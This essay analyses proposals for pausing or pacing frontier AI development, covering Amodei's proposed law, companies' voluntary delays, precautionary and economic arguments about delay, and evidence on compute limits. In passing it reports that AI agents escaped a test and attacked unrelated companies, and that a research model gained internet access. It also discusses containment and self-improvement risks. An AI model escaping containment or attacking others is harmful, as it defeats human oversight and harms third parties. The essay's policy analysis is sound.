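In the November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for a US law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. Finally, it would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. This last principle is a conditional pause with legal force. The government could stop internal training as well as public releases, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

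The limit on AI that improves AI is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which then builds the next, without human involvement or understanding. He writes that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. Under his proposal, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could make the wait substantially longer.

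Such a wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model lets them work one and a half times as fast as the old one did. In a 90-day wait, they would do work that would have taken 60 days with the new model, so they would lose 30 days. The loss recurs with every generation of models, and grows if each new one speeds up research more than the last.

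The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but thinks this one is too short. Lifland gives the median results from the group's model of AI progress, generously assuming that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
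| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

### What the companies' own restraint has amounted to

Companies slowed down several times in 2026, though no law required it. Sam Altman said the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI said it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

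Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions. He also wanted the time used more to add serious preventive controls.

Anthropic slowed down without being prompted by an incident of its own. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports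 that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to projects such as alignment. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to harm the company much.

The company also adopted a small version of Amodei's speed limit as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it almost left him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He now thought slowing to 85 was a fairer comparison.

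Häggström assumes that once AI starts improving itself rapidly, six more generations of Claude will be enough to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. If each new model again made research one and a half times as fast, the waits would add about 28 days, which happens to match the AI Futures Project's four weeks.

The same group estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Its forecasters used their model of AI progress to estimate the effect of starting one pretraining run six weeks late while the company's other research continued. The model gives a range of answers because its inputs are uncertain, and the forecasters think the median is slightly too low.

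The figure is probably so small because a pretraining run is only one source of progress. During the six weeks, researchers can still look for better methods and improve existing models by post-training, and the delayed run can use whatever they find. If all of this work had stopped for six weeks, the effect would have been much larger. METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so they lengthen by about 30% in six weeks but by less than 2% in two or three days.

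The estimate covers only the delay in capabilities, while Amodei's purpose was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of work by 100 more people might reduce the risk even if dangerous models arrived on almost the same date. But Amodei also argued in September that an extra year or two could make a great difference, and nothing the companies have done voluntarily has added nearly that much time.

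### The AI Futures Project's plan

Lifland and his colleagues think even a year or two would not be enough. They expect people to need many years to learn with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. The US lead over China is far shorter, so they conclude that a slowdown in the United States alone can't make the risk very small.

Their plan begins with a pause in AI research and development, which would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while looking for ways to slow China too.

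The AI Futures Project described its preferred outcome in July in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, require more openness from AI companies and spread power among more companies and countries. Elsewhere, the group says the US government could already require American companies to pace their work, with little time to set up the rules.

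The plan reverses the usual conditional pause by stopping development first and restarting it if the negotiation fails. It therefore doesn't depend on anyone noticing a dangerous capability in time, but somebody would still have to decide when the negotiation had failed. Companies losing money during the pause would want that decision early, and people who expected no deal would see little point in stopping.

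### Whether anyone would see the sign and keep the promise

Tests give only a rough idea of what a model can do, so the trigger for a conditional pause has to be set well below the dangerous level. Suppose models became dangerous once they could complete tasks of a certain length. If the length they can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a trigger at half the dangerous length gives 3.6 months' warning. A year's warning would require a trigger at about a tenth of the dangerous length, when many people would see no danger.

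The July breach was about as clear a warning sign as supporters of triggers could have hoped for. AI agents escaped from a test and attacked unrelated companies, but the damage was small enough to recover from. Axios reports that the breach rattled even Altman, a leading advocate of rapid progress. People at the rival companies also took it seriously, and Amodei urged them all to act as though it had happened to them.

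But the companies had no agreement about what such an incident obliged them to do. OpenAI stopped for a while and then resumed. Employees asked for tools, and Amodei asked for slower progress. Each response may have been proportionate, but none resembled the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, in which the other developers also stop when one developer's model fails a test. Amodei made his proposals for a law on 30 November, more than two months into the 6 to 12 months in his September warning.

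Even a clear trigger is useless if a company drops its promise before the trigger is met. Anthropic's original responsible scaling policy committed the company to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and adopted more flexible responses. One board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

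PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a fuller explanation from the new policy. If one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be correct, but Anthropic could have reasoned the same way when it made the promise. A pause is triggered only when a company has a very capable model, and its rivals are then likely to be close behind. The condition Anthropic gave for abandoning its pledge was therefore likely to hold whenever the pledge mattered.

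Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race they now cite as their reason. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he argues that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always advocated "well-considered regulation". The 2023 defenders of these policies had counted on companies to go further than supporting regulation in general, and to ask legislators to make the companies' own promises to pause binding on everyone.

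Mowshowitz doubts the wider strategy of leading by example. Amodei hopes that a successful company with good safety practices will lead its rivals to copy them, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that this strategy draws Anthropic's competitors into a faster race to superintelligence and towards a safety standard he considers woefully inadequate.

The law Amodei now proposes would at least bind his American competitors as well as Anthropic. Officials would still have to recognise a dangerous model, and Lifland expects bitter disputes over their decisions because the science of assessing risk is so immature. He supports giving the government this power anyway because he trusts companies even less to judge their own work. To slow progress now, however, his group prefers to cap the compute companies may use for AI research and development, which would not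 require anyone to show first that a model was dangerous.

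## Whether ignorance of the risk favours stopping

Anyone who wants to stop AI development before it has been shown to be dangerous has to explain why ignorance is a reason to stop. If we don't know how dangerous the next model is, it could be safe, and we may know just as little about the dangers of a pause. Lawyers, philosophers and economists faced the same problem decades ago in arguments about pollution and dams. Their better answers all depend on some further fact about the choice, such as whether a mistake can be undone.

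### Weak and strong precaution

International declarations contain two main versions of the precautionary principle. The weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. The strong version, in the UN General Assembly's 1982 World Charter for Nature, is that people should not go ahead with an activity if they do not fully understand the harm it might do.

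The weak version gives supporters of a pause only a little help. It rules out the reply that governments should wait until the science is settled, but it leaves open which measure to take and requires that the measure be worth its cost. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the international principle to AI and finds that, because scientists still disagree about the threat, AI belongs to a class of risks that could in theory require precautionary regulation. Even if that is right, the regulation might be compulsory testing rather than a halt.

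The strong version of the precautionary principle would justify a pause almost by definition. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it is "literally paralyzing", because every step a government could take, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A halt on AI might delay cures or drive development into secret laboratories. Nobody fully understands those harms, so the strong principle would forbid both the halt and the training.

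*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle as a rule about who must supply the evidence. A firm that wants to create a risk has to study it and show that it is acceptable, much as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. This avoids the paralysis by treating the status quo as the safe default, which is harder to accept if you are dying of something AI might cure. A drug company can begin with a trial on a few dozen volunteers, but no developer knows how to run a small trial of a superintelligence, so for now the same burden of proof would amount to a ban.

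Sunstein proposed two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, as an investor pays a little now for the right to act in future. When catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for the second principle: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and nobody can put a probability on some dangers.

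Neither principle recommends stopping regardless of the sacrifice. The chip tracking and other preparations that Peter Barnett of MIRI recommends are an option in Sunstein's sense, and they require fairly little sacrifice. A halt is an option that requires much more. It is worthwhile if continued training would make the preparations useless, and Barnett's analysis of irreversible pathways suggests it would.

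### Choosing the option with the best worst case

A more demanding rule, called maximin, tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to everything, it would keep people from ever crossing a road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that it is nevertheless reasonable under certain conditions:

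1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
4. The threats they consider are realistic.

AI probably meets the fourth condition. Hopster, in a paper on climate uncertainty, reports that all scholars of the principle seem to accept this condition, since without it people could justify forbidding anything by inventing a disaster. Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 took the risk of extinction seriously, so the threat is at least not a fantasy.

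The first condition is also met if the estimates are as poor as most people think. But Scher and colleagues often argue from a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who trusts that figure enough to argue from it has a usable probability, so they don't need maximin.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might care little about what superintelligence could add to life, but a patient with motor neurone disease would care a great deal. MIRI itself says that too strict a limit would leave huge value unused.

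The third condition raises a subtler problem, because maximin favours a pause only if its worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of continuing. If a secret project could still build a misaligned superintelligence during the pause, both options have extinction as their worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A supporter of a pause must then estimate how likely the secret project is, which requires the kind of probability that maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

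Some philosophers doubt that any single rule captures what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a collection of different practices, of the kind found in navigation systems, fits people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. A milder approach may be more useful here. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case: people without sharp probabilities should decide as though the odds were against them, and worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Someone who accepts the 10% figure could use the second reason to give a catastrophe, say, twice the weight of its expected loss, while still counting the benefits of AI.

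### The value of waiting

Economists have a separate argument for caution that does not depend on giving the worst case extra weight. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that when one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own.

Take an invented example. A government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam. There is a 90% chance that the valley is ordinary, in which case the dam brings a net gain of 10. There is a 10% chance that it holds something irreplaceable, in which case the dam brings a net loss of 50. Building now is worth

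0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4,

so the government expects to gain by building. Now suppose that a survey will settle the matter within a year and that waiting costs 1. The government would then build only if the valley proved ordinary, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. It should wait, even though building today looks like a good bet.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) cites a more recent result of the same kind by Acemoglu and Lensman, who show that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are partly irreversible.

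With AI, unlike the dam, the survey might find nothing, and somebody else might build while the government waits. A simple inequality, again only an illustration, includes both possibilities. Waiting pays if

p × q × (1 − r) × L > c.

p is the chance that continuing leads to a catastrophe, q is the chance that the pause lets people discover the danger and avert it, and r is the chance that someone else builds the dangerous system anyway. L is the loss in a catastrophe and c is the loss from the delay.

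Suppose p is 0.1, q is 0.3 and c is 0.0075 L. If r is 0.5, the left side is 0.1 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) × L = 0.015 L, which is twice c, so waiting is better. If r is 0.8, the left side is 0.006 L, which is less than c, so waiting is worse. The two sides are equal when r is 0.75. Someone who gives catastrophe double weight would still wait at r = 0.8, because the left side would be 0.012 L.

The inequality has no term for ignorance, so someone who knew nothing about these quantities could not say whether to wait. A supporter of a pause needs to believe that the chance of catastrophe is more than tiny, that people would learn something useful during the pause, and that most rivals would stop too. The last two beliefs are disputed, and the value chosen for q is generous. If a year of safety research cuts the risk by a tenth, as in Carlsmith's example of a fall from 20% to 18%, then q for a one-year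 pause is only 0.1. With p at 0.1 and r at 0.5, the pause would not satisfy the inequality.

### What a year of delay costs

The value of c in the example comes from Carlsmith's figure of 60 million deaths a year, or 0.75% of the world's people. If L is the death of everyone alive and superintelligence would have prevented all the deaths during a year's pause, c is 0.0075 L.

This is an upper bound on deaths, because it assumes that superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived. Even very good medicines need trials, factories and clinics. If superintelligence at first prevented a third of deaths, c would be 0.0025 L, and waiting would be better until r reached about 0.92. But a count of deaths leaves out illness, poverty and everything else that AI might relieve without saving a life.

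The loss from pausing also grows with the length of the pause. A ten-year pause would lose roughly 0.075 L. With p at 0.1, it would need at least a 75% chance of averting the catastrophe, even if nobody else built anything. The case for a short pause therefore doesn't justify one lasting decades, unless the risk is much higher or we also count people not yet born.

### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most developed case against long delays. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without surgery and might die during it. Waiting for a better surgeon can make sense, but not for long, because the disease may kill the patient first.

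Bostrom counts only people alive today and gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that everyone dies. That holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same reasoning would give a limit of 33%.

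He then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/s) × ln[p₀ (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk today and s is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, s is about 0.105 and the best delay is eight months. People would then launch with a risk of nearly 19%, because at that point another year's research would save fewer lives than the year would cost.

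The delay is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. From a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives no delay if the risk falls by 1% a year, because research that slow isn't worth waiting for. It gives a delay of about nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but less than two years if it falls by 90%, because the research is soon finished.

Later versions of the model give less weight to distant years, value additional years less as lives get longer, and allow for better lives after superintelligence. These changes lengthen or shorten the delay without overturning the general result. Bostrom also separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, from the time between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, when researchers can study the real system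 and use its help. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

In one version of Bostrom's model, people do not know how risky the finished system is, and they test it as they make it safer. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and wait if they do not, rather than to fix a date in advance. Waiting has value here too, but the wait comes after the system is built. The tests can identify a terrible system, though they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

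Bostrom differs most from MIRI on when to pause. He would stop when a dangerous system exists and researchers can learn most from it. MIRI thinks that is too late, since the weights could leak or the system could act on its own. Bostrom's plan requires developers to keep an AGI contained for months while they work on it, but in 2026 OpenAI failed to contain much weaker agents during a test.

Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, and an exemption for national security might move AI development into the military.

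### What the answer depends on

Carlsmith is probably right that Bostrom's 2.5% is too high. Bostrom himself writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, whereas an annual death rate of 2.5% among 8 billion people would mean 200 million. The figures differ because he spreads deaths evenly over time. People now alive may well have 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths are decades away, so a pause of a few years would lead to far fewer deaths than his formula implies.

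The table shows how much this matters when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first two rows use Bostrom's formula. The third uses the rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which is to wait as long as another year would raise the chance of a safe launch by more than the yearly chance of some other catastrophe. That row uses Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1% for the yearly chance of another catastrophe.

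| Yearly cost of delay | Launch when the risk falls to | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people now alive (Bostrom) | 19% | 8 months |
| 0.75% of people now alive (present death rate) | 6% | 11 years |
| 0.1% chance of losing the whole future | 0.9% | 29 years |

The second delay should be slightly shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The third counts only the future of humanity. Even so, people who agree on how dangerous AI is can reach answers ranging from months to decades, depending on what they count. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

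Readers who discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong focused on the same assumption. One rebuilt the model and assumed people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. In the 20% case, the optimal delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and each person could still expect about 1,000 years of life. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the optimal delay was at least 28 years in every scenario in Bostrom's basic table.

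Another reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence, although he accepts that such a breakthrough could justify waiting much longer. Others pointed out that he leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would refuse the gamble. He thinks few would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. This seems fair, since a heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but nobody has asked most people whether they would take the risk of superintelligence. Bostrom replied to similar critics on LessWrong that analysing a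 choice does not settle who should make it. He added that he would not defend the interests of existing people as the only correct standard, and that those interests are one part of a more plausible view.

### Whether the case for delay is utilitarian

Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be right if it lowers the risk of extinction. A civilisation that spread through space could hold vastly more people than have ever lived, so a small increase in the chance of reaching that future would outweigh the delay. Many supporters of a pause still rely on this reasoning.

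Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize (not Peter Barnett of MIRI), thinks this argument fails for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to settle space, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist and might build a large civilisation. A utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible and doesn't care who has it, would need a reason to think that the AI civilisation would contain less wellbeing than a human one. Barnett says that supporters of delay rarely give one, and concludes that they are relying on a preference for the human species.

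If he is right, the remaining concern is the danger to the 8 billion people alive now, who also stand to gain from faster medical progress. Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one point. The death figures support both judgements, since they make a year's delay about as bad as 0.75 points of extinction risk and a decade's about as bad as 7.5. He favours acceleration because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

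Some of Barnett's critics accept the description. They value human beings, or the things human beings care about, and see no reason to apologise for it. Most people are not strict utilitarians, so showing that an argument is not utilitarian does little to refute it. Other critics argue on utilitarian grounds that nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious, and that a universe full of unconscious machines might contain no wellbeing. Barnett replies that the uncertainty is symmetrical, because an AI civilisation might equally be better than a human one.

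Replacing people with AI successors can't be reversed, though, whereas a delay leaves people free to create those successors later, once they know more about whether machines have experiences. This gives even an impartial utilitarian some reason to delay, provided that somebody would learn the answer and the decision would still be open. Barnett doubts that a delay would have any lasting effect on the far future, and nobody has shown that it would. But he also needs confidence to treat a human future and an AI future as equal in value.

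### Growth against extinction

Economists have asked the same question about income. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year and carries a constant yearly chance of ending humanity. Society can switch it off at any time. It should keep going as long as

d × v ≤ g,

where g is the growth rate, d is the yearly chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year.

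People value their lives more as they grow richer, so v rises, and at some point further growth is no longer worth the risk. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. Economists describe this with a number usually written γ, and a higher γ means that it stops sooner. With a 1% yearly risk, Jones obtains these results:

| γ | How long to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted |
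|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, whatever its γ, because 2% of 6 is more than 10%. Jones says he made up both risks as examples, but they show how much a small error in an estimate nobody can check would change the policy.

For anyone whose γ is 2 or more, additional wealth is a poor reason to accept a real chance of extinction, because even unlimited consumption would add only a limited amount to their welfare. Longer life is a stronger reason, because it can be compared directly with the lives at risk. Jones finds that if AI would halve death rates, even people with a γ of 3 would accept an extinction risk of about 25%. In his model, as in Bostrom's, the strongest reason to hurry is therefore medical, though the medical benefits are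 the least certain of those promised.

*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow for pauses. A coding error at first kept the program from finding the best length of pause in every case. Houlden corrected it in August 2025, and in the new results, some pause is best for certain values.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, asks instead what safety is worth. Americans' usual choices about risk imply that a person would pay about $100,000, more than a year's output per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. He doesn't discuss a halt, but a government that hasn't tried this spending has a cheaper measure available, unless safety research can't use the money in time.

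Models of economic growth can also count against delay. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. In later work, he and Philip Trammell found that faster growth usually lowers the total risk of catastrophe, even if it raises the risk for a while. People spend less time at each dangerous stage, and as they become richer they give up more consumption for safety. A halt would keep them at a dangerous stage for longer.

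This argument applies best to dangers that continue year after year, such as nuclear weapons. If most of the danger from AI lies in building a superintelligence, delaying its construction adds little danger. Aschenbrenner and Trammell also accept that their result can fail if policy is bad enough or if speed itself adds enough risk. MIRI believes both are true of AI.

### When nobody trusts the estimates

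All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has a sound one. In 2024 they also argued that, to be legitimate, a government that restricts what people may do must give them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. This objection is strongest against drastic measures such as a global halt.

Supporters of a pause reply that unreliable estimates of the risk may as easily be too low as too high. A government that lets training continue is also relying on a guess that the risk is small enough to accept, and it imposes the consequences on people who never agreed to them. The estimates of the benefits are no more reliable, as nobody has measured how long people would live under a superintelligence.

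A government only needs to know whether the chance of catastrophe is high enough to make a pause worthwhile, not its exact value. With the earlier values for q and c, the threshold for a year's pause is 5% when r is 0.5 and 12.5% when r is 0.8. Researchers' estimates fall both above and below these thresholds. If the harm from delay is instead the 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe, with the whole future at stake, the 5% threshold falls to 0.7%, and a government could pause on quite weak evidence.

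Uncertainty about the risk can also make research into it more valuable. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is either 1% or 19%, and each is equally likely. The expected loss is the same as with a known risk of 10%. But if a year's research could show which figure is right, a government could resume training in the first case and extend the pause in the second. It could not tailor its decision in this way if it already knew the risk was 10%. So ignorance favours a pause if the pause would reduce that ignorance and other developers do not build the dangerous system in the meantime.

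## Whether a compute limit would hold back AI capabilities

A compute limit can stop developers from building a dangerous system only while building it takes more compute than the limit allows. Better methods keep lowering the compute needed, so critics say a fixed limit would soon be too high to prevent dangerous systems. MIRI agrees that this would happen if research continued without restrictions.

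Take an invented case. Some ability needs a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is 400 times MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24. If the compute it needs falls by a factor of r each year, the ability comes within the limit after

t = ln 400 / ln r

years. That is about 5.5 years at threefold a year, 2.6 years at tenfold and 1.5 years at sixtyfold. Researchers have published estimates near all three rates.

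### Why the estimates differ

The threefold figure comes from a statistical model that Anson Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024 to language models from 2012 to 2023, counting only pretraining. With updated data, their 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The ability in the example might therefore take anywhere from less than a year and a half to 15 years to come within the limit.

The sixtyfold figure is one of two results that Aaron Scher reported for MIRI. He took models released between 2023 and 2025 and, at each of about a dozen levels of test score, picked out those that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model. A line through these models shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell. The median line fell sixteenfold a year, and Scher's weighted average fell almost sixtyfold. One line in that average fell 30,000-fold a year, based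 on a few models released within seven months, so the median is probably the safer number.

A commenter suspected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. Scher removed them and the median stayed at sixteenfold. The commenter withdrew the point but still thought the estimate too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests.

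Scher measured how fast developers catch up. They can do so partly by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. But distillation doesn't help developers surpass the best existing model.

MIRI's limit would leave the best existing models in use, and developers could train new models on their outputs. They might match the existing models with training runs of 10^24 FLOP within a couple of years. More people would then have models this capable, but the originals would be running anyway. To surpass the originals, developers would need new methods, and the slower estimates of progress are probably more accurate for that.

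Ho's best guess is now that training methods, counting all kinds of training together, become ten times as efficient each year, with a range from 2 to 50. He finds even this rate puzzling, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look very different in design. They appeared almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, and that some improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

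### Whether the gains depend on large training runs

If improvements in methods save more compute in larger runs, some of the progress credited to better methods really came from growth in compute, and a compute limit would slow it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They first removed modern features one at a time from a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Most of the features saved less than half the compute.

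Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a series of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. If the trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, all the methods they studied together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,400. Most of that saving comes from the Transformer itself and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data. In small runs, all the improvements they could find cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 100. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in methods.

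That conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP and that the paper extends the results by five orders of magnitude. The paper also leaves out post-training.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, examined the other explanation by combining public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The joint gain was only 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, the ability in the example would take 13 years to come within the limit. But Patel and Han think their runs were too small to show many of the gains, and they did not study post-training or data generated by other models.

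Compute seems to matter most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the advance there to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from methods that all developers share. It also finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where a limit would put every new model.

The best evidence that a limit would not slow research much comes from MIRI itself. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. The experiments behind the original Transformer took about 4 × 10^19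 FLOP, far below the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval.

Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. The compute used per innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a limit might then start to hold back innovation.

These findings are compatible, since a method can take little compute to invent and still save little until someone uses it in a large run. Under a limit, researchers could keep inventing such methods but would struggle to tell which were worth using. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing, but adds that a lasting limit could lead researchers to look for methods that make better use of small runs.

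MIRI's limit is also almost 80 times the 2023 budget in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, so developers would keep the savings already found at that scale and lose only those that come from growing further. A limit would probably make progress slower than tenfold a year, perhaps much slower, but nobody has good grounds for expecting progress to stop.

### Restricting research as well as training

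Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They give three reasons for doing it anyway.

Steady progress in efficiency would force inspectors to watch ever smaller clusters. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, a rule that covers clusters of more than 16 H100s would have to cover single H100s after about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps, with little warning. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. A very different approach to AI might also need very little compute. Humans learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

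The draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training outside monitored sites or of evading the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Officials would class each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled. Controlled work would be allowed under monitoring, but nobody could fund, teach, publish or host prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general AI capabilities.

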